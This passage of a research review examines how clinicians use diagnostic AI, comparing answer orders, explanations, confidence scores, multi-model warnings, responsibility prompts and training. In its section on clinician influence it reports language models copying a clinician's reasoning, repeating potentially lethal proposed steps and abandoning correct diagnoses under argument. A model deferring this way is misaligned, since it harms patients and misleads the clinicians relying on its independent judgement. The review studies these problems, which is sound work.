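| On request | The clinician sees the AI's answer only after asking for it. | Nothing extra unless the clinician asks |

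In the MASAI trial, the AI judged first, and radiologists saw its risk score before the images. Showing the AI's output only on request is the easiest way to protect clinicians' independent judgement, but a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for it, so it would do little for a patient whose cancer the clinician never suspected.

For software that reads medical images, the clinician-first and parallel orders are nearly the same, because the software receives only the image and the clinician's opinion can't influence its output. The two orders can differ a lot for a chatbot, which may be given the clinician's answer before it produces its own.

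### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing, such as recording an answer first, is older than clinical AI. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs", in which they pause to reconsider a case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions in *To Trust or to Think*.

They recruited 260 people online, showed them pictures of meals and analysed the answers of 199. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds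 for it.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion immediately. But it didn't improve accuracy overall. Participants rejected more bad advice, but apparently also more good advice. When the AI was right, they were correct an estimated 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, based on the averages.

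The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment provides no evidence that recording an answer works better than a short wait. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chooses an order based on staff preference may therefore choose the one that protects patients least. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the forcing designs significantly helped only people who enjoy mentally demanding work.

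Replacing an ingredient is very different from reading a scan. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested specialists on a task from their own field. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's.

For findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered before seeing the AI's answers were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answers immediately. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right slightly less often (94% compared with 96%). These differences are small and uncertain. If they are real, answering first raises accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right, so it produces more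 correct answers only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this study was right about 94% of all findings.

Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad, but anchoring was weaker for critical findings, where mistakes would have been most dangerous. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, 76% of the AI-first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65% for the group that answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming. They suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings.

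Answering first took hardly any extra time, with an average of 191 seconds per X-ray compared with 189 for the other group, although individuals varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The times were similar possibly because radiologists who had already answered spent little time reconsidering. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first kept their judgement independent, but they made almost no use of the AI's answers, which were more accurate than their own.

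### The Everett trial

The physicians in the Goh trial scored much lower with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a more structured workflow would help. They reused the Goh trial's vignettes and scoring, but instructed GPT-4 to produce its own analysis of each case first and then compare it with the physician's. GPT-4 presented the comparison in a table, with points of agreement and criticisms of each diagnosis, and invited discussion.

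Seventy US physicians took part, 39 of them residents and almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six cases, and the researchers randomised them to one of two orders:

- **AI first (27 physicians).** They pasted the case into the system, read its suggested diagnoses and next steps, and then gave their own answers. They could ask for the comparison table.
- **Clinician first (43 physicians).** They answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case together with their answers, read the AI's analysis and the comparison table, and kept or revised what they had written.

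The clinician-first group's original answers also served as the measure of performance without AI.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinician first | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with AI than physicians did without it. The 3-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues call the whole trial exploratory, so the result is only moderate evidence that putting the AI first is better.

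Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the clinician first, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clinician-first average rose to 723 seconds after excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure, for example by leaving out their own answers when they pasted in the case. Cases that took more than ten minutes with the AI first therefore took about one to one and a half minutes longer, on average, when the clinician answered first.

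Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians reconsidered their first answers. In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The physicians may also have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise, which would make the 75% too low.

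The AI's output contained no planted errors, so the trial compares the two orders when the AI is usually right and anchoring on its answer usually helps. It can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

### When the clinician influences the AI

The facilitator of the Everett trial noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just pasted in. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. In the clinician-first group, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of cases. The researchers estimated how much overlap to expect by chance by comparing the same physicians' diagnoses with analyses from the AI-first group, where the AI had seen only the case. All three appeared in 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

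This happened even though the AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. The sample covered only two of the six vignettes, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss. A physician who suspects a clot in the lung and then sees it on the AI's list will probably feel more confident. If the AI listed it only because the physician had, their agreement isn't evidence that the diagnosis is right.

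*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how much this matters. It tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model worked on every case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had not considered the correct diagnosis.

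After reading the misleading reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that reasons before it answers, was barely affected. After reading the expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, but the expert's list contained that diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying the list.

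The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated how much harm each next step proposed by the imaginary clinician could do. Of the steps they thought could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated about 78% at least once in its 20 attempts at the case. Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

Arguing with the AI isn't a reliable way to settle a disagreement either. When a clinician's message argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they changed their answer only about 27% of the time. Whether these models changed their answer therefore revealed little about whether the clinician was right. Newer models have since replaced them all, so a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

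In three of the models, adding a statement that the clinician was unsure of their reasoning recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, and the models still benefited from the expert's reasoning. A simpler and probably safer solution is to give the AI only the case and hide its answer until the clinician has recorded theirs. The clinician does the same work as in the Everett trial's clinician-first group, but the AI cannot copy their answer. A colleague's suspected diagnosis in the case notes can still influence the AI, so the hospital may want to leave that out too.

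### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested both orders with an AI that got steadily worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, 13 November 2026). The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors.

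The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with a visual display of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half first classified each sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and classified the sound again.

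The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Average accuracy with AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The answers the clinician-first group gave before seeing the AI's recommendation did not become significantly less accurate, so the cases, including the mismatched ones, were not getting much harder. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so anyone who switched to agree with the AI gave up a correct answer.

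Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a 5-point scale, even though its last ten recommendations had all been wrong.

Over the whole experiment, the two groups did about equally well, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected the clinician-first group to resist the failing AI better. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the clinician-first group was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the AI-first group 65%. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are also the percentages of the AI's errors that each group caught.

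The trial is some evidence that recording an answer first doesn't reliably protect people from a failing AI, but it doesn't show that answering first makes clinicians worse at catching errors. The gap of 12.5 percentage points is little more than one heart sound out of ten, and each group had only 24 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap, based on the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from −2 to 27 points. The statistically significant result (*p* = 0.037) was that the groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks.

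The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the clinician-first group, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Participants had heard that the system was 96% accurate, so those who kept disagreeing with it could reasonably conclude that they were the ones making mistakes.

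This might also explain why answering first could backfire. Someone who records "normal" and then sees the AI's "abnormal" is clearly contradicted, and in the last block this could happen up to ten times in a row. The disagreements may be less noticeable when people see the AI's answer first, because they haven't yet committed to their own. Nobody has tested this, and the vet study suggests otherwise, since its radiologists kept nearly all of their first answers.

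### What could reconcile the two trials

Neither the Everett trial nor the heart-sound trial found a benefit from having the clinician judge first. In the Everett trial, physicians did better with AI than without it, whether they or the AI judged first. In the heart-sound trial, however, participants in the later blocks did worse with AI than the clinician-first group did before seeing the AI's advice.

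The simplest explanation is that one AI was good and the other was bad, so giving in to the AI equally often helped in one trial and harmed in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician is right in 75% of yes-or-no cases, makes mistakes independently of the AI, and gives in to the AI in half of all disagreements. The physician's accuracy rises to 81% if the AI is right 87% of the time, but falls to about 63% if the AI is right 50% of the time, which was the AI's average over the whole heart-sound trial.

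The trials also differed greatly in how clinicians could settle a disagreement with the AI. Physicians in the Everett trial had about ten minutes per case, could read the arguments for and against each diagnosis, and could question the AI. The heart-sound participants saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal", and could replay the recording. When the AI gives no reasons, clinicians can only weigh their own confidence against its reputation. The researchers had told the heart-sound participants that this reputation was excellent, but those in the Everett trial reminded physicians that the output could contain errors and encouraged them to challenge it.

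Experience may also matter. Nearly half of the heart-sound participants reported no professional experience, while the veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years. Inexperienced people may have more reason to abandon a first answer when an AI contradicts it. Schlicker and colleagues found that accounting for work experience didn't change their results, but a trial with 48 people could easily miss such an effect.

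Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the Everett trial with errors planted in the AI's advice in about one case in ten. They would randomise physicians to judge before or after seeing the advice, and to an AI that gives reasons or one that gives only a diagnosis. If the AI's quality is the main explanation, all four groups should do better than unaided physicians on cases without planted errors and worse on cases with them. If physicians settle disagreements well because the AI gives reasons, the groups given reasons should catch more of the errors without rejecting more good advice.

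### Choosing an order

The evidence doesn't justify always making clinicians judge first. When a tool is clearly more accurate than its users and has a stable record, putting the AI first is probably at least as good and somewhat faster. The case for clinicians going first is stronger when the tool is new to the hospital, when its accuracy may have changed, or when clinicians are about as good as the AI at the task.

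Answering first also has benefits that none of these trials measured. The recorded answers show how well clinicians do without the AI, which a hospital needs to know to tell deference to the AI from ordinary mistakes. Answering unaided gives clinicians regular practice, which Schlicker and colleagues suggest may help preserve clinicians' diagnostic skills.

A hospital can get part of this benefit by having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer in only some cases. If answering first adds 90 seconds per case, a clinician with 50 cases a day would spend an extra 75 minutes doing it in every case, or seven and a half minutes doing it in a random tenth of them. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

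Answering first makes less sense for drafts and summaries, because a doctor who has already written a reply to a patient does not need the AI's. Before opening the AI's draft, the doctor could instead note the two or three points the reply must cover. This might help them notice omissions, which are hard to spot in fluent text, but it is untested.

Whichever order a hospital chooses, it needs a rule for disagreements between the clinician and the AI. Without one, experienced staff may keep their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists did, and less experienced staff may give up correct ones, as in the heart-sound trial. The software could show a prompt whenever the two answers differ, but the clinician still wouldn't know which answer is right. For serious decisions, the hospital could send the case to a second clinician who has seen neither answer, or order another test. This takes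 extra time only when the answers differ.

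## Designing what clinicians see beside the AI's answer

Whether clinicians see the AI's answer before or after giving their own, designers must decide what to show beside it. Options include an explanation, a confidence score, a warning from other AI models, or a prompt when the clinician and the AI disagree.

All of these are meant to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. One way to judge them is to subtract the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept from the share of correct advice they accept. The gap was only 16 percentage points for the surgeons who saw mock overlays. A display that makes clinicians accept more advice of both kinds may leave the gap unchanged, yet it still raises their overall accuracy if the AI is usually right. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make a display look safe when it only makes clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice.

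### Heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes saliency or heat maps as the prevailing type of explanation in medical imaging. These maps highlight the areas of an image that most influenced the AI's output.

The best-known test of whether heat maps protect clinicians from a faulty AI is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, including three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw heat maps.

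University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The heat maps shown to clinicians highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which was a clue to the bias.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
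| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps could have lowered accuracy slightly further or reversed more than half of the loss. A hospital shouldn't count on heat maps to expose a biased model, although the study doesn't prove that they are useless.

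A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI's output, but not why. If the map highlights the lower right lung, the AI may have correctly detected pneumonia or mistaken something else for it. A highlighted spine is more suspicious, but only to someone who knows that models can infer a patient's age from bone and use it as a shortcut. AuntMinnieEurope reports that two thirds of the participants didn't know that patient demographics could systematically bias AI.

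This is a problem for rules that rely on explanations, such as the FDA's exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. In this experiment, clinicians could see part of that basis on the screen and still followed the biased model.

Heat maps may not add much to a good model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant, and some of it could have come from practice, since the neurosurgeons always saw the heat map last.

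Other studies are more favourable to explanations, but one of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In those cases, anything that makes people agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, even an explanation that would be just as convincing if the advice were wrong.

### Written explanations

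Language models can explain their answers in words, which clinicians should find easier to check than a coloured patch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, compared three formats. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, including whatever mistakes it had made, in one of three formats:

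- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

In the table below, a radiologist "accepted" the advice if they gave the AI's diagnosis, or the first one on its list. Most acceptance rates are ranges because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

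| Format | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, which seems right when compared with the list. But radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation rejected wrong advice just as often as those who saw the reasoning. The advantage of reasoning over the single diagnosis seems to have come instead from GPT-4 being right in one more case out of 20 when it was told to reason step by step, and from radiologists accepting more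 of its correct answers.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the AI's accuracy. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the reasoning group still did better than the single-diagnosis group. When they compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, reasoning had no significant advantage. With AI, the radiologists scored between 90% and 96% on those cases, so the AI was probably right in nearly all of them, and we can learn little from them about catching errors.

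When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists in the reasoning group accepted it 90.8% of the time with a correct explanation and 94.0% of the time with an incorrect one. If they were using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, flawed reasoning should have made them more suspicious. Some may have recognised the right diagnosis and paid little attention to the text, but the result is still a reason to doubt that they were checking the reasoning step by step.

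The poor result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. That could explain why they miss a diagnosis that isn't on the list. But in three of the seven cases where the AI's first suggestion was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Part of the problem may have been that radiologists treated the top-ranked diagnosis as the answer.

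The comparison between formats is also imperfect because the groups didn't face the same errors. The AI was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning, and the list might have contained more plausible mistakes. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may make errors that are harder to recognise.

The evidence moderately favours showing clinicians a single diagnosis with its reasoning over a ranked list, at least when the AI is wrong as often as GPT-4 was. Asking staff which format they find most helpful wouldn't have revealed this, because the three groups rated the AI's advice about equally helpful.

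### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 out of 100 answers with a score of 90% are correct. Clinicians with limited time can then use it to decide which answers to check most carefully. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and its 20 least confident answers include 7 of those errors. A clinician who checks those 20 carefully will find an error in about one in three, while the other 80 contain only 3 errors. But if most of the errors have high scores, a clinician who follows the scores will pay less attention to the answers that are wrong.

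There is little direct evidence on clinicians. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a study in which participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answers. Correct predictions helped them. Wrong predictions either made no significant difference or led them to a wrong answer, and the researchers think the probabilities shown with the predictions may be one reason. A person unfamiliar with a rare syndrome has little basis for questioning a prediction shown with a high probability.

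Some participants also saw which areas of the face had influenced the AI. When the AI was wrong, these participants lost more confidence in their answers than those who saw only the prediction. This suggests that an explanation might counteract a misleading score, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

Before showing clinicians a vendor's confidence scores, a hospital should check them against its own cases. It can group past answers by score and see what share of each group was correct. If answers with scores above 95% are wrong as often as those with scores around 70%, the hospital should leave the scores off the screen.

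### Warnings from other models

Whatever leads a model to a wrong diagnosis may also make it too confident in that diagnosis. One alternative to using the model's own confidence is to have other models rate the answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which followed the earlier Qazi trial of planted errors.

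Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning. The group shown this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

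The method for setting the traffic light appears in the trial's registration, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva's page of the same title:

1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. If the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, the light is red. If it is above that but below 100%, the light is orange. It is green only if the average is 100%.

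Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% (an invented figure). Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% average 83%, so the light is orange, even though one rating is much lower than the others. When two ratings are 95%, the third has to be below 50% to turn the light red. A hospital that wants to catch a single low rating could use the lowest rating instead of the average, but it would get more false warnings.

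The 7.6-point benefit is an average over all six vignettes. If the whole benefit came from the three with planted errors, the warnings raised scores on those by about 15 points each. In the earlier Qazi trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points on average, so the warnings may have prevented roughly half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

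The trial is encouraging, but its warned group also saw ChatGPT's test accuracy, so either the warning or the accuracy figure could have produced the benefit. Seeing the figure might have reminded physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But a high figure could also make them trust a failing AI for too long, as may have happened in the heart-sound trial. Any accuracy figure a hospital displays should be recent and come from its own patients.

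Warnings will also be less reliable in a clinic, where errors are much rarer than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of red lights are justified. If only 2% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 16 justified red lights and 98 false ones, so only about one in seven is justified. Clinicians might learn to ignore the warnings, or might reject good advice because of them.

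### When the models share an error

If all three models rate a wrong recommendation highly, the light will be orange or green, and the clinician will see what looks like a second opinion supporting the recommendation. Averaging ratings from more models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

The trial wasn't designed to show how often this happens. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the models were rating mistakes they might never have made themselves. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating ChatGPT-5.1's own mistakes, and it seems likely to repeat at least some of them. The other two models come from different companies, which should help, but all three may get difficult or unusual cases wrong.

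When the traffic light fails to mark an AI error red, it can reassure clinicians and make them less likely to catch the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians catch 40% of the AI's errors without a traffic light. With one, they catch 60% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked orange or green.

| 10 wrong recommendations | Caught by clinicians |
| --- | --- |
| No traffic light | 4.0 |
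| Traffic light, 8 errors marked red | 5.2 |
| Traffic light, 3 errors marked red | 3.2 |

With these numbers, the light helps overall only if it turns red for more than half of the AI's wrong recommendations. If it turns red for fewer than half, it is worse than having no light, even though each red light on a wrong recommendation helps.

A hospital can estimate this before showing warnings to anyone by collecting recommendations that its AI got wrong in real cases, having the other models rate them, and counting how many would have been red. It should do the same with a sample of correct recommendations to find the rate of false warnings. Planted errors are a poor substitute because they are likely to make the warnings look better than they are.

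Ordinary software can check a recommended dose against the patient's kidney function, or a new drug against the patient's allergies, without using a language model. Such checks cover only a few kinds of error, but they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the AI.

### Prompts about responsibility

Another option is to remind clinicians that the decision is theirs. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several such reminders with 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam, half easy and half difficult.

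In every group, the physicians first recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physicians went on to the next case. If not, the software gave them the option to revise theirs. The message about responsibility differed between groups. The trial's protocol, filed with the ISRCTN registry under the same title, describes each group's message.

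| Group | Message | When it appeared | Correct final diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | None about responsibility | n/a | 59.2% |
| Full | The clinician alone is responsible for the final decision, whether or not AI is involved | At the start and throughout the task | 59.6% |
| Equal | The clinician and the AI share responsibility equally | At the start and throughout the task | 49.6% |
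| Dynamic | Actively verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision | When the physician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. The confidence interval ran from about 9 points worse to 10 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. But there is little reason to expect much from this message, because most doctors already know they are responsible, and the reminder doesn't help them work out which of the AI's answers are wrong.

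The equal group scored 9.6 points below the control group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made these physicians less careful, though they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. Until someone measures that, it seems sensible to keep phrases such as "you and the AI decide together" off the screen.

The dynamic group scored 12.5 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Liu and Wu attribute this to the timing of the prompt, which came just as the physician had to choose between two diagnoses. That is plausible, but according to the protocol, the dynamic group also saw the AI's confidence level, so the improvement could have come from the confidence level, the prompt or both.

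The other results make the confidence level a plausible reason for the dynamic group's improvement. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, and to a similar extent, but only the dynamic group became more accurate. Its members therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to change their minds, and knowing how confident the AI was could help with that. A prompt to verify the information could help too, but the physicians had little time to act on it. According to ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the whole session took about 10 minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each case.

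To find out which mattered, researchers would need to show the prompt to one group and the confidence level to another. They should also report how often the AI was right, which Liu and Wu don't. If GPT-5.2 answered nearly all of these exam questions correctly, the dynamic group may have done better mainly by accepting more of its advice, and the result would be weak evidence about how well people resist bad advice.

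The physicians in the dynamic group also appeared to judge their own accuracy very well. On a scale from 0 to 1, Liu and Wu measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.04, compared with 0.15 in the control group. A gap of 0.04 is surprisingly small, because over ten cases, a physician who correctly estimated a 70% chance of being right each time would typically have a gap of about 0.1 from luck alone. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

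The study is also limited by its small size and its use of written cases. The researchers entered it in a trial registry only after it had finished, although they had recorded their plan on another platform beforehand. An editorial notice with Liu and Wu's article advises readers to assess its claims about effectiveness carefully.

### Using disagreement prompts in practice

A disagreement prompt works only if the clinician has recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, as every physician in the Liu and Wu experiment did. If the AI's answer comes first, a clinician swayed by it will enter a matching diagnosis, and the software will detect no disagreement.

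The prompts also can't help when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. In the experiment, physicians whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next case, with no chance to reconsider. This saves time, but hospitals should occasionally send matching cases to a second clinician, especially when a shared mistake would be dangerous.

Liu and Wu acknowledge that prompts may also lose their effect as clinicians get used to them. If a clinician and an AI are each right in 90% of cases and make mistakes independently, they will disagree in up to 19% of cases, so a clinician with 50 cases a day could see nine or ten prompts. The hospital could reduce that number by showing a prompt only when the two diagnoses would lead to different treatment. The prompt could also name the finding or test that would best distinguish between them, which would give the clinician a more specific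 task than taking responsibility.

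## Training clinicians to question AI advice

A prompt or a warning light can tell a clinician to look again, but the clinician still has to work out which answer is right. Upskilling is meant to help with that. A course on clinical AI can teach three quite different things:

- how to operate the tool, for example how to write a prompt that includes the patient's kidney function
- how and where the tool fails, for example that it invents references or misreads a certain kind of scan
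- how to reach one's own answer, compare it with the AI's and decide between them

Learning to operate an AI tool mostly helps clinicians get more out of its good advice. They also need to learn how it fails so that they know when to be suspicious. To review its output well, they need practice in forming and defending an independent judgement, but courses seldom provide that practice.

The 20-hour course in the first Qazi trial included prompting and critical evaluation. *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education* reports that formal AI teaching for medical students is scarce and mostly conceptual, and that students rarely learn to check an AI's output against guidelines or research. *Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education* proposes a module focused on AI failures, in which students would learn to interpret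 error rates, ask whether a tool has been tested outside the hospital that built it, and compare a skin-disease model's accuracy across racial and ethnic groups.

Frehywot and Vovides (2026), in *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency*, propose training that is less closely tied to patient care. They want health workers to understand five layers of AI technology, from energy supply and chips to models and applications, and argue that this helps people recognise unreliable outputs. It could help someone who buys software for a hospital, but knowing why a model needs special chips does not help a doctor notice that its diagnosis is wrong.

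A short workshop at the Mayo Clinic comes closer to what reviewers need. Stephenson, Daum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a 30-minute session for internal medicine residents. After ten minutes on the reasons for the session, the limits of LLMs and how to write prompts, each resident asked an LLM of their choice about a fictional patient and compared the result with those of one or two colleagues. The teacher then spent eight minutes on three checks:

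1. Rephrase the question and ask the model about its uncertainty, to see whether the answer changes.
2. Compare the answer with guidelines, research or the sources it cites.
3. Decide whether it suits this patient.

The first check is the weakest, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The residents also compared the AI's answers with each other without first recording their own answer.

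After the workshops, 79.5% of respondents were confident that they could appraise AI output critically, up from 60.4%. The share who worried about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%. Stephenson and colleagues didn't test whether the residents found more errors, and in other experiments confidence has predicted this poorly. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) writes in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that no validated test of these skills exists, and that older questionnaires on digital health skills measure how skilled people think they are.

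### Higher scores with good advice

One trial seems at first to show that training works. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 60 physicians in Pakistan who took an AI course that included specific training on LLMs. Qazi and colleagues then randomised them to work through up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, using conventional resources either alone or with an LLM. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025. LUMS, the researchers' university, says that Nature Health has since published it and that the LLM was GPT-4o.

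Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised US physicians' scores by only 2 points. The larger gain in the Pakistani trial may not be due to its course, because the physicians there had far more room to improve. Without an LLM, they scored 42.6%, compared with 74% in the US trial. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had also taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of having GPT-4o but not the effect of the course.

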